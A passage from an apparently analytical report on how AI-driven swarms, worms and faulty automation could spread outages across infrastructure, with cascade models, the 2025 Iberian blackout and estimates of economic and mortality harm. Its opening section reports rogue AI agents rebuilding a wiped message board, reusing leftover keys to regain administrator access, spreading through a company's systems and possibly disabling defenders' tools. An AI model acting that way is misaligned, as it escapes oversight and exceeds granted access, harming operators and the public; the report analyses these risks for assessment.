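Computing power is a tighter limit. A hijacked camera can send junk traffic, but it cannot run a large AI model. The model's files are also far too big to spread as quickly as Slammer did, since a terabyte takes more than two hours to cross a one-gigabit connection. A swarm could instead keep its models in a few places and spread small programs that take orders from them. The small programs would spread much faster, but defenders would have only a few places to shut down.

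Renting servers to run the agents need not be expensive. Suppose a server that can run 50 agents costs $20 an hour. A swarm of 1,200 agents would need 24 servers, which would cost $480 an hour, or about $11,500 a day. Agents that reason for a long time would cost more. Some thieves already avoid paying. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon observed an ARTEX campaign that used stolen passwords for AI services to fund its search for more of them. AI companies can cancel such accounts when they notice the theft, but they can't cut off someone who runs a freely downloadable model on stolen servers.

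The best evidence that autonomous software can persist is that OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after the company wiped it. On 19 July, agents using a different model also found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. But all this happened inside one company, which eventually switched the models off. A botnet can also persist without remaining useful. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers starting in 2008, stayed on many of them for years, while a group of companies blocked the internet addresses from which it was supposed to receive orders.

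Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* objects that more capable AI is not automatically more dangerous, since it can also detect attacks better. OpenAI gives this some support by claiming that the safeguards in its public products, some of which it had turned off for the tests, would have flagged the July activity. But such safeguards only protect against models whose companies keep them on, and an attacker can choose a different model.

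On this evidence, autonomous software seems unlikely to gain control of the whole internet by September 2027. A swarm that disrupts one major provider is easier to imagine, because it would need less access and could do its damage before anyone cut off its computing power.

### Software that needs the network too

Little in the public record suggests that rogue agents aim to cause outages. The agent at Hugging Face "wasn't trying to break things", an employee who worked on the company's own report told Fortune (2026). A swarm that seeks computing power has reason to avoid causing outages, because it needs electricity, working data centres and connections between them, and because an outage would draw attention. Criminals who hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency have the same incentive, and some of their programs limit how much of a machine they use or remove rival programs from it.

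Autonomous software has an incentive to protect only the parts of the network it needs, and that incentive helps only while the software can predict the effects of its actions. OpenAI's agents overloaded the software service that failed on 4 July, although they relied on it for messages and internet access. Each agent could gain from sending more traffic, but their combined traffic brought the service down. The Morris worm overloaded the machines it ran on in much the same way.

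A swarm could cause other outages as side effects. It might take capacity that a hospital was using, change passwords to keep control, or crash a system so that it restarts with altered software. The Hugging Face attackers tried this last method on their test targets. If the swarm detected that defenders were about to remove it, it might disable their tools. Defenders could also cause an outage by shutting down networks to contain the swarm.

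### The public record so far

As of early December 2026, no rogue agent is publicly known to have caused an outage across several sectors. Replit's agent damaged one customer's database, and OpenAI's agents knocked out one internal service. After the November outages, US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an unnamed contact's suspicion that a superintelligent AI was responsible, but also said he was 98% certain the incidents were not cyberattacks. Officials and the affected companies have reported no evidence of malicious AI, according to IBTimes UK.

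Agents with these abilities are new, so the absence of a case is weak evidence about what will happen next year, and the last column below relies heavily on the Hugging Face incident.

| | Malfunctioning automation | Worm | Rogue AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds to hours; 45 minutes at Knight Capital | Minutes to hours; Slammer reached most of its targets in ten minutes | Hours to days; under 13 hours to spread through parts of Hugging Face |
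| Reach | Systems its owner lets it change, and whatever depends on them | Any connected computer with the right weakness | Systems for which it can find a flaw or a password |
| Persistence | Continues until someone switches it off; may resume after a restart | Lasts while unprotected computers remain connected | Can leave keys and accounts behind, but needs a model running somewhere |
| Adaptation to defenders | None, beyond its programmed responses | None in the three historical cases | Finds new routes when defenders close old ones |
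| Ease of stopping | Easy once engineers identify the program; repairs can take much longer | Hard, because many owners have to act; one effective block keeps working | Easy if the models run on one company's computers; much harder if copies run elsewhere |

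## Calculating how far a disruption spreads

If a worm or a rogue agent stopped half of a country's digital services, an assessor who had traced the dependencies would know which other services would be affected, but not how much of each would stop. Researchers have three main ways to calculate this, and each needs different information. In the table, a node is any single point in a network, such as a power station or a router.

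| Method | What it estimates | What the assessor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Inoperability input-output model | The share of its output each sector loses | How much each sector loses when another one stops |
| Interdependent networks | Whether two linked networks fall apart | How the nodes connect, and which node in one network needs which node in the other |
| Overload model | How far a failure spreads as work moves elsewhere | The load and spare capacity of every node |

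### Losses that pass from sector to sector

Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted a method that the economist Wassily Leontief had developed to trace how a change in one industry affects the others. Their inoperability model is a single equation:

q = Aq + c

- q lists the inoperability of every service, from 0 (normal) to 1 (stopped).
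- A is a table of coefficients. The entry in row i and column j is the inoperability that service i would suffer if service j stopped completely.
- c lists the losses that the event causes directly, before any knock-on effects.

The coefficients below are invented. Digital services lose 0.5 of their output, and nothing else fails directly.

| Service affected | If digital services stop | If payments stop | If transport stops |
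|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 0.6 | – | 0.1 |
| Transport | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Food | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Writing P, T and F for the inoperability of payments, transport and food, the three rows become:

P = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1T = 0.30 + 0.1T

T = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2P = 0.15 + 0.2P

F = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3P + 0.4T

Payments and transport depend on each other, so their equations have to be solved together. Substituting the transport equation into the payments equation gives P = 0.315 + 0.02P, so P = 0.315 ÷ 0.98 = 0.32. Transport is then 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.21, and food is 0.05 + 0.096 + 0.086 = 0.23. With dozens of sectors, a computer solves the equations using the formula q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

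It is also possible to let the losses spread in rounds, using each round's results to calculate the next.

| Round | Digital | Payments | Transport | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.315 | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.321 | 0.213 | 0.229 |
| Final | 0.50 | 0.321 | 0.214 | 0.232 |

The rounds are steps in the arithmetic, not hours or days. They show that most of the food sector's loss is indirect. A food company that considered only its own computers would expect to lose 0.05, about a fifth of the total loss.

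### Where the coefficients come from

If payments' dependence on digital services were 0.9 instead of 0.6, payments would lose 0.47 and food 0.29. The result is only as accurate as the coefficients. Many studies take these from national economic accounts, which are detailed and free.

Coefficients from those accounts measure what a supplier loses when a customer stops buying. In an example from Barker and Santos, in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, Sector 1 produces $1 million of goods a day and sells $500,000 of them to Sector 2. Its coefficient for Sector 2 is 0.5, because it would lose half its sales if Sector 2 closed. Someone assessing a power cut is usually more concerned with what customers lose when the supplier stops delivering. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) applies the method to power cuts and describes its results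 as "upstream" losses, because they fall on suppliers. Such a calculation covers the lost sales of a coal mine whose power station has stopped buying coal, but not the lost output of a bakery that has no power for its ovens.

The meaning of c changes in the same way. Barker and Santos use it for lost customer demand, while *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) uses it for inoperability that an outside event causes directly, as in the example above. An analyst who takes A from one kind of study and c from the other will get a precise result with no clear meaning.

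Some economists object to the whole approach. Dietzenbacher and Miller argued in 2015 that Leontief's original equations give the same results once you divide the losses by normal output, according to *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023). *Return of the inoperability* (2019) describes "unrest" among researchers over the point. The objection is correct for studies based on economic accounts, where inoperability is just lost output as a percentage of normal output. But the equation is still useful when operators supply the coefficients. An assessor can ask each operator how much output it would lose after a day without each input, and compare the answers with past outages. Spending on an input is a poor guide to how much a company depends on it, since a supermarket's login service may be among its smallest bills.

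Fixed coefficients also imply that losing twice as much of an input does twice as much damage. But a payment company with two data centres, each able to carry all its traffic, would lose no capacity if one failed and all of it if both did. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) uses a different coefficient for each range of inoperability, which is more realistic but requires estimating more coefficients. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes larger economic models, known as computable general equilibrium models, in which businesses can substitute one input for another. These suit disruptions that last months better than those that last hours, because a shop cannot find a new payment company within hours.

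### How stock delays the loss

The equation gives the final level of loss but not when the loss reaches that level. Suppose the food sector's entire loss of 0.232 consists of missing deliveries, and shops hold spare stock equal to one day's normal sales. The stock would cover the shortfall for 1 ÷ 0.232, or about 4.3 days.

| Day | Deliveries missing | Stock used | Loss to shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
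| 1 to 4 | 0.23 a day | 0.23 a day | 0 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 6 onwards | 0.23 a day | 0 | 0.23 a day |

If deliveries recover by the end of day 4, shoppers notice nothing. In a ten-day disruption, the stock reduces the total loss from 2.3 days' sales to 1.3. But any loss from failed card payments at the till begins on the first day, because stock can't prevent it.

A buffer in one sector also protects the others. In one of Barker and Santos's two-sector examples, a disruption stops 15% of production in a sector that produces $2 million a day, and production then recovers gradually. Without stock, the two sectors lose about $2.15 million over 30 days. With $400,000 of finished goods in the damaged sector, they lose $1.64 million. The saving of about $515,000 exceeds the value of the stock because the stock also helps keep the other sector working. Barker and Santos point out that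 this method suits warehouses better than electricity, which is hard to store, although a backup generator can serve the same purpose.

### Two networks that need each other

The inoperability model treats "electricity" or "payments" as a single block. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; final version in *Nature*, 2010) instead models the individual nodes in two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. In the model, a node works only if its partner in the other network is working and it is connected to the main group of surviving nodes in its own network.

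A small example has six power stations in a row, numbered 1 to 6. Each station powers the control computer that shares its number. The computers have a separate network, in which computer 3 reaches the others only through computer 1.

1. Station 2 breaks down. Station 1 loses its connection to the rest and stops.
2. Computers 1 and 2 lose power.
3. Computer 3 is still running, but it has lost its only connection, so station 3 stops too.
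4. Stations 4 to 6 and their computers are still connected, so the cascade ends there.

One breakdown stopped three stations. Station 3 had working equipment and an intact power line to its neighbour, and a map of the power lines alone would have shown it as safe.

For large networks with randomly placed links, the outcome depends on the average number of links per node, a. Let p be the share of nodes left after the first failure and S the share still working at the end. If both networks have the same average, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to

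S = p(1 − e^(−aS))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node is connected to the main group. It is squared because the node and its partner both have to be connected. For a single network, the same equation applies without the square.

The two equations behave very differently near their limits. A single random network keeps a main group as long as p is above 1/a. A pair needs p to be above 2.4554/a. (The paper's abstract prints the number as 2.445, but its derivation gives 2.4554.) With an average of four links, the single network survives until 75% of its nodes are gone, whereas the pair collapses at about 39%. Solving the equations for a = 4 gives these results:

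| Nodes removed at first | Still working, single network | Still working, pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0 |
| 70% | 9% | 0 |

In the pair, losses in one network cause losses in the other, which cause further losses in the first. If enough links remain, each round does less damage than the last and the process stops. Just below the threshold, it continues until nothing works. The pair therefore drops from 31% working to nothing, while the working share of the single network falls smoothly towards zero. The early figures would give an operator little warning of the pair's collapse, since the 10% row looks almost the same for both.

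Buldyrev and colleagues also found that well-connected hubs, which help a single network survive random failures, can make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one link, and if that node fails, the hub fails too. For a fixed number of links, having more hubs also means having more of these weakly connected nodes.

### What the network model leaves out

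The threshold is less sharp in real networks because they are finite, but this is a minor problem. A larger problem is that connection alone doesn't determine whether something works. A power station can be connected to the grid but have no spare power to send, and a town cut off from the main grid can sometimes run on a local generator. The model also leaves out operators, who might drive to a substation and work the switches by hand when its computer fails.

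It also assumes that every node depends completely on its partner, but a mobile mast with batteries can run for a few hours without grid power. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin later found that weakening the dependence between the networks can make the collapse gradual rather than sudden, a result cited in *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018).

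Korkali and colleagues raised the most damaging objection to the connection-counting model in 2017. They simulated the flow of electricity and found that linking a power grid more closely to its communications network usually made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could see trouble and respond to it. The connection-counting model cannot represent this benefit, so its percentages are a poor forecast for any real grid. The model is more useful as a reason to look for places where two services need each other, and to give at least one of them a buffer.

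### When the load moves

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, a paper from 2002, modelled the flows. They assumed that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route, so a node's load is the number of these routes that pass through it. Each node can carry somewhat more than its normal load:

C = (1 + α)L

C is the node's capacity, L is its normal load, and α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load. When a node fails, traffic takes other routes. Any node whose new load exceeds C also fails, and the traffic moves again.

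Suppose a simpler version has three servers, A, B and C, which carry 50, 30 and 20 units. If α is 0.5, their capacities are 75, 45 and 30 units. When a server fails, the remaining servers split its load equally.

| First failure | New loads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 55, C 45 | Both exceed their capacity, and everything stops |
| B | A 65, C 35 | C fails, A receives 100, and everything stops |
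| C | A 60, B 40 | Both carry on |

If the three servers instead share the same 100 units equally, each normally carries 33.3 and has a capacity of 50. If any one fails, the other two carry 50 each, which is exactly their capacity. The total capacity is 150 in both arrangements, but the uneven one survives only the loss of its smallest server.

Motter and Lai found the same pattern in much larger networks. They simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few very busy hubs, and the failure of a randomly chosen node usually had little effect. But when nodes had 20% spare capacity (α = 0.2), removing one of the busiest shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Using a map of 6,474 of the internet's networks from January 2000, they calculated that losing one major network could disconnect more than 20% of the rest, even with spare capacity of up to 40%.

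The number of connections a node has can be a poor guide to its importance. In their analysis of the electricity grid of the western United States, removing a node with many links did not cause a large cascade, but removing one with a very high load cut the largest connected part of the grid to less than half its size, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. The next failure may also be far from the first. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) gives an example in which overloads jump across the network, so an operator watching only the area around the first fault would miss them.

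The basic model's assumptions fit some systems better than others. Electricity spreads over every available path instead of taking the shortest one. An overloaded internet router may slow down or drop messages without failing, and the usual routing protocol does not move traffic away from congestion. Operators can also cut off some customers to keep service running for the rest, which the model does not allow.

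The Microsoft email outage described earlier is a closer match, because each frozen server's users moved to the others. In the simplified version, each server carried 89.5 units with a limit of 90, so α was about 0.006. An assessor can calculate α for a real service from its load in its busiest hour and its tested limit. The calculation should use the number of servers still running during maintenance, not the full set.

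### What incident records show

All three models can produce a large cascade if the analyst chooses suitable inputs, so they need checking against real failures. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) looked for patterns in data up to June 2009 from a database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions worldwide, drawn from news reports.

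Cascades were fairly common, but they followed few paths. Most began in energy or telecommunications and spread in one direction, to the services that depend on them. *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011), which analysed the same kind of reports, found that most also stopped quickly. Very few failures passed from one sector to another and back.

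The records support the inoperability example, in which the loop between payments and transport raises the payments loss only from 0.30 to 0.32. They give less support to the model of interdependent networks. In that model, networks collapse because damage passes back and forth between them, which reporters rarely described.

News reports also have gaps. A journalist covering a power cut will mention the stopped trains but may never hear about a laboratory that lost samples because its courier was on one of those trains. Deeper cascades are therefore probably more common than the database shows. The data also predate the move of many tills, pharmacies and banks to shared cloud services, which may have created new ways for failures to spread.

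### The Iberian blackout, hour by hour

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. The first large loss of generation came near Granada at 12:32:57 Spanish time, and both countries' grids collapsed within 27 seconds. Investigators from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the blackout to a cascade of excessive voltage. Power plants disconnect automatically to prevent damage when voltage is too high, and some of these plants had been helping to hold it down. Each loss pushed the voltage higher, which disconnected more plants. The Spanish government's inquiry found no sign of a cyberattack.

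The electrical times below come from ENTSO-E and the internet figures from Cloudflare, which compared traffic with the previous week. The payment entries are rougher because they come mainly from press accounts of individual shops and customers.

| Spanish time | Power | Telecoms | Payments | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both grids collapse | Internet traffic falls by about 50% in Portugal and 60% in Spain | Card terminals and cash machines without backup power stop | Electric trains and metros stop; traffic lights go out |
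| 13:00 to 14:00 | Lines from France and Morocco feed parts of Spain | Many mobile masts run on batteries or generators | Many shops close or accept only cash | Staff evacuate metros; airports use generators |
| About 17:30 | Most areas still have no supply | Traffic is about 90% below normal in Portugal and 80% in Spain | Terminals with charged batteries often have no signal | Passengers are still stranded on trains |
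| About 23:00 | Spain has restored roughly half its supply | Service returns as power does | Cards work again where there is power and a signal | Eleven Spanish trains still await evacuation |
| 00:22 to 04:00 | Portugal's transmission grid is back at 00:22, Spain's at about 04:00 | Recovery continues | Recovery continues | Most services are still suspended |
| Tuesday morning | More than 99% of Spanish demand is back | Close to normal | Mostly normal | Metros and long-distance trains restart, some of them late |

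Spain's prime minister said rescuers had helped about 35,000 rail passengers, who were stranded because their trains had no power. So transport depended on electricity directly rather than through telecoms or payments.

The telecoms column can be used to test whether coefficients stay fixed. Electricity's inoperability was close to 1 all afternoon, but Portugal's internet traffic was down by half at first and by nine-tenths five hours later. The coefficient would therefore have had to rise from about 0.5 at lunchtime to about 0.9 by early evening. The first drop probably came mostly from customers' home routers losing power while the telephone companies' equipment was still running. The later drop also reflects batteries running out at the masts. Planners who relied on figures from the first hour would have overestimated how many people could still phone for help that evening.

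The blackout provides little support for the model of interdependent networks. The grid collapsed in 27 seconds, too quickly for a loss of public telecoms to have made any difference, and the masts did not fail at the same time as the power stations that supplied them. Communications mattered more for restarting the grid, which is a separate problem.

Motter and Lai's model fits Spain's grid collapse in that each failure made the next more likely. But nodes in the model fail from overload, whereas Spain's plants disconnected because voltage was too high, a problem that tends to be worse when lines are lightly loaded. A grid with ample spare capacity on every line could still have collapsed in the same way.

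### Adding AI to the calculation

Recent work on AI in infrastructure mostly describes how failures might spread without calculating how far. Thapa and colleagues include spread between systems as one of their five kinds of risk, but their survey is qualitative. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical power grid in which AI agents buy and sell electricity. The agents might all trade the same way at once, raise prices without an explicit agreement, or develop forms of communication that nobody designed. These scenarios are plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how many customers would lose power.

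*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems handle ordinary variation well but struggle with cascades unlike anything in their training data. It still accepts full automation for tasks such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, provided engineers have built in safeguards. The Iberian collapse supports this exception, because no operator could have read and approved a proposed action in the time available.

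Until someone builds a model for AI agents, an assessor can represent different kinds of autonomous software by changing the inputs to existing models. If digital services and transport both use a faulty AI model, c should include the fault's direct effect on each sector. In the earlier example, if the fault directly stops 0.2 of transport as well as 0.5 of digital services, transport's inoperability rises from 0.21 to 0.42 and food's from 0.23 to 0.32, even though the dependencies between sectors haven't changed.

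A worm's initial damage corresponds to the first removal of nodes in the network model. If the worm disables a program that 40% of nodes use, a pair of networks with four links per node passes the threshold in one step. The model assumes that nodes are removed at random, but nodes with the same software are rarely scattered at random, so the true threshold could be higher or lower.

A rogue agent is harder to model because it can choose its next action after seeing the effect of the last one. The three equal servers could survive any single failure, but the remaining two would then each carry 50 units, their limit. An agent that noticed this could stop both by sending one more unit to either.

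## Estimating harm by how long a disruption lasts

The spread models in the last section estimate how much of a service stops, but the harm also depends on how long it stays down. Losing a fifth of a country's food deliveries for an afternoon costs shops some money, but people may go hungry if the loss lasts two months.

The table below lists the likely effects of a disruption by how long it lasts. Effects marked "observed" happened in a real incident, those marked "modelled" were calculated from stated assumptions, and those marked "conjectured" are reasoned guesses. The rows for hours and days are based on failures that were short or hit only part of a sector. The rows for weeks and months describe a case in which most of a country's providers are down at once.

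| | Food | Medicines | Transport | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Tills stop; chilled food spoils if cooling fails (observed) | Queues; some patients leave without medicine (observed) | Planes and electric trains stop (observed) | Shops take only cash (observed) |
| Days | Gaps on shelves, worst where there is one shop (observed) | Staff work on paper and put urgent cases first (observed) | Cancelled flights and container backlogs (observed) | Late wages and refused bills (observed) |
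| Weeks | Fresh food runs out, then most packaged food (modelled, from shop stocks) | People with long-term illnesses run out (conjectured) | Only priority journeys run (conjectured) | Companies cannot pay staff or suppliers (conjectured) |
| Months | Smaller harvests, if electricity has also failed worldwide (modelled) | Factories run short of ingredients (conjectured) | Vehicles stand idle for lack of parts (conjectured) | World output falls, with recovery by the third year (modelled) |

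Individual companies have had longer disruptions than the second row suggests. In January 2022, the British crisp maker KP Snacks told retailers that a ransomware attack would stop it processing orders safely for at least two months, according to *Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's. But customers could buy another brand of crisps, so the case doesn't show what would happen if most food suppliers were disrupted for a month.

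### After the buffers run out

Harm rises slowly while a buffer lasts and quickly afterwards. Suppose patients collect 28 days of tablets at a time, on dates spread evenly over the month, and each still has a week's supply left when collecting more. If every pharmacy stops dispensing, nobody runs out in the first week. After that, one in 28 patients runs out each day.

| Length of outage | Patients without tablets by the end | Average days missed per patient |
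|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 25% | 0.9 |
| 21 days | 50% | 3.5 |
| 28 days | 75% | 7.9 |

The four-week outage causes nine times as many missed days as the two-week one, because more people are without tablets, and for longer. An official who extrapolated from a harmless first week would badly underestimate the harm in the next three.

The harm also depends on which medicine people miss. Someone with type 1 diabetes can die within days without insulin, whereas a week without a cholesterol tablet usually does little harm. An assessor should therefore calculate the buffer separately for the few medicines that people cannot safely miss.

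### Counting the money

The crudest estimate of a company's loss multiplies its normal daily sales by the number of days it was down. This exaggerates the loss if customers only postpone their purchases, and it ignores the costs that a company avoids when it sells nothing. A better formula is

Loss = (missed sales − sales recovered later) × margin + extra costs

The margin is the share of each sale left after subtracting the cost of the goods and any other costs the company avoids when it doesn't make the sale. Suppose a furniture shop normally sells £100,000 a day and is offline for three days. It misses £300,000 of sales, but customers make 70% of those purchases the next week, so it permanently loses £90,000 of sales. With a margin of 40% and £15,000 of overtime, the total loss is £36,000 + £15,000 = £51,000, about a sixth of the missed sales.

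The proportion was similar for the food wholesaler UNFI in 2025, when its estimated loss of net income was about a seventh of its lost sales. The loss to the country is even smaller if some customers bought the same goods from a competitor. An airline recovers less of its lost sales than a furniture shop does, because it cannot sell seats on past flights.

Within five days of the CrowdStrike failure, Parametrix, a company that sells insurance against cloud outages, estimated its cost. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers the 500 largest American companies by revenue, except Microsoft. About a quarter had disruptions and lost an average of $44 million each. Health care companies lost $1.94 billion, banks $1.15 billion and six airlines about $860 million.

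The estimate counts lost revenue and increased expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. If it did not account for postponed sales, it probably exaggerates losses in health care the most, because hospitals can reschedule many cancelled appointments. Patients may still have suffered from the wait, but company accounts don't include that harm.

The average loss of $143 million per airline is also misleading, because Delta later put its own cost at about $500 million. If both figures are right, the other five airlines' losses averaged about $72 million.

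Insurance covered only a small part of the $5.4 billion loss. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) assumes that insurers pay 10–20% of such losses, because large companies agree to bear the first part of a loss and buy policies with low limits. That gives an insured loss of $0.54–1.08 billion and leaves the companies with $4.3–4.9 billion. Fortune (2024) reports similar estimates of the insured loss, $300 million to $1 billion from the broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the analysts CyberCube. These estimates support Parametrix's insured figure but not its $5.4 billion total, which no other firm calculated. That total also leaves out smaller companies, other countries and the knock-on losses of customers.

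### A trillion-dollar scenario

The insurance market Lloyd's of London, working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, estimated a far larger loss of $3.5 trillion in world output over five years from a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system (Lloyd's, 2023). This is the probability-weighted average of three scenarios, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion in the mildest to $16 trillion in the most extreme.

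The model assumes that the attack disrupts many industries that rely on payments, reduces productivity and makes consumers less confident. Countries with more online shopping and larger financial sectors lose more. Most of the damage comes in the first year, and the world economy recovers fully by the third year.

The probabilities are harder to interpret because Lloyd's describes them in two conflicting ways. It gives the three versions chances of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% "in the next five years", but also calls them events that happen once in 30, 200 and 1,000 years. An event that happens once in 30 years has about a 16% chance of happening within five. Lloyd's expected loss of $140 billion fits the five-year reading, since the three chances add up to 3.94%, and 3.94% of $3.5 trillion is about $140 billion. If the percentages are yearly chances instead, the chance of an attack within five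 years is about 18% and the expected loss is roughly $640 billion.

Lloyd's gives a reason to doubt the higher chance, which is that most payment companies run their own software and share few components, so an attack would need to be extremely sophisticated to stop them all. It also admits that there are few past cases for estimating the cost or the probability. Lloyd's sells cyber insurance, so it benefits if customers worry about such attacks.

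The loss estimates for the payments attack and the CrowdStrike outage measure different things, so the roughly 650-fold gap between them doesn't show how much worse the attack would be. Parametrix counted the direct losses of about 125 companies over a few days, while Lloyd's modelled the whole world's lost output over five years, including knock-on effects. Lloyd's method does deal better with postponed purchases, because a sale that moves from Monday to Thursday still counts towards the same year's output.

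### Deaths in hospitals under attack

The best evidence on deaths comes from American hospitals. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a list of ransomware attacks to claims records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The list has 74 attacks from 2016 to 2021, which affected 163 hospitals.

A hospital under attack sends ambulances elsewhere, so the patients who arrive afterwards differ from its usual ones. The researchers therefore focused on patients already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, and compared their death rate with that of patients who had left in the previous five weeks. People still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers also measured this difference in death rates at similar hospitals that were not attacked and subtracted it.

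Using this method, Neprash and colleagues estimated that an attack added 1.27 percentage points to an average death rate of 3.7%, a relative increase of 34%, or about one extra death for every 79 patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. When they instead used hospitals attacked later as the comparison, they found an increase of 1.40 points, or 38%.

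The finding is credible but uncertain. Without the two largest attacks, the main estimate falls to 1.15 points and its confidence interval just includes zero. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's earlier draft of *Hacked to Pieces?* used a less closely matched comparison group and found an increase of only 0.77 points, which could more easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.07). The draft also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the extra deaths may have been among people who would have died within weeks anyway.

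Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients who would normally have gone to the attacked one. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* describes the strain this can cause. However, Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among the neighbours' existing patients. If one faulty program stopped every hospital in a region, the death rate could rise by much more than 1.27 points.

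English hospitals hit by the WannaCry worm in May 2017 had higher mortality that year, but the disruption was probably too short to explain it. The worm led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments over four days, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that affected hospitals scored 7.3 points higher on a mortality index for that year (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1). On such indices, 100 usually means the expected number of deaths, so 7.3 points is about 7% of a year's expected deaths. Four days could add that many only if deaths on those days rose to more than seven times the normal number, and people would have noticed such a rise. More likely, hospitals with outdated computers also had other problems that raised mortality.

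### Deaths after blackouts

Blackouts affect people at home as well as in hospital. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared daily deaths during New York's August 2003 blackout, when parts of the city had no power for more than a day, with the number expected for the season and weather. Deaths from disease rose by 25% (95% confidence interval 12% to 41%) and deaths from accidents by 122% (28% to 287%), which together came to about 90 extra deaths. Deaths did not dip afterwards, as they would have if the blackout had only hastened deaths by a few days.

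Puerto Rico went without power for much longer after Hurricane Maria knocked out its grid in September 2017, and many homes had none for months. The government first counted 64 deaths. Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 extra deaths by the end of the year, with a 95% confidence interval of 793 to 8,498. Researchers at George Washington University used death records instead and estimated 2,975 extra deaths by February 2018, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290. The government adopted the estimate of 2,975.

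In the household survey, families blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted health care. This suggests that many people died because they lost services, but the hurricane also wrecked homes and roads, so neither study can separate the deaths caused by the blackout from the rest.

The first official count was so low partly because of how doctors record deaths. If a man's oxygen machine stops and his heart fails, his death certificate may list only the heart failure. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing total deaths with the number they would have expected, but chance makes that comparison unreliable for small groups. A hospital with 200 patients and a death rate of 3.7% expects 7.4 deaths, and chance often makes the number as low as 5 or as high as 10. An attack that raised the rate by 1.27 percentage points would add about 2.5 deaths, too few to distinguish from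 chance at one hospital. Researchers can see the effect only by combining many attacks, and most of the outages in this report affected too few patients, or were too brief, for researchers to measure their effect on deaths this way.

### Harvests without industry

No outage has shown what happens to farming after months without electricity, so estimates rely on models. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the electrical grid has failed worldwide and that most industry has stopped with it. A solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, an extreme pandemic or coordinated cyberattacks could cause this.

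The researchers began with maps of how much wheat, maize, rice and soya each area grows, and how much fertilizer, pesticide, irrigation and machinery its farmers use. They used a statistical model to estimate how yields depend on those inputs after allowing for climate and soil. They then reduced the inputs and recalculated the yields.

In the first year, while farmers ration the remaining fuel, fertilizer and pesticides, yields fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop. Once those stocks are gone, yields fall by 35–48%. The worst losses, up to 75%, are in Europe, the Americas and parts of India, China and Indonesia. Most African countries lose less because their farmers currently use fewer industrial inputs.

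The real fall could be greater. The model leaves out improved seed varieties for lack of data, and Moersdorf and colleagues say this probably makes their estimate too low. Its predictions for mechanized farms are also based partly on data from farms that never had tractors. Those farms have oxen and people who know how to plough with them, but a farm in Iowa that lost its diesel would not.

Hunger depends on more than the size of the harvest. The four crops supply 57% of the calories people eat, so if all four harvests fell by 40% and nothing else changed, total calories would fall by about 23%. People could make up some of that loss by eating maize and soya that now go to livestock, provided that someone could transport the crops.

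These figures assume the loss of electricity, not just the internet. If networks failed but power stations and fertilizer factories kept running under local control, the harvest would probably be much larger than the model predicts. The 35–48% loss would apply to an internet failure only if that failure also shut down the grid everywhere and kept it off.

### Would losing the internet end civilization?

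The claim that it would depends on a long chain of events:

1. Software disables most networks in most countries at about the same time.
2. The disruption outlasts the stocks, batteries and fuel that keep essential services going.
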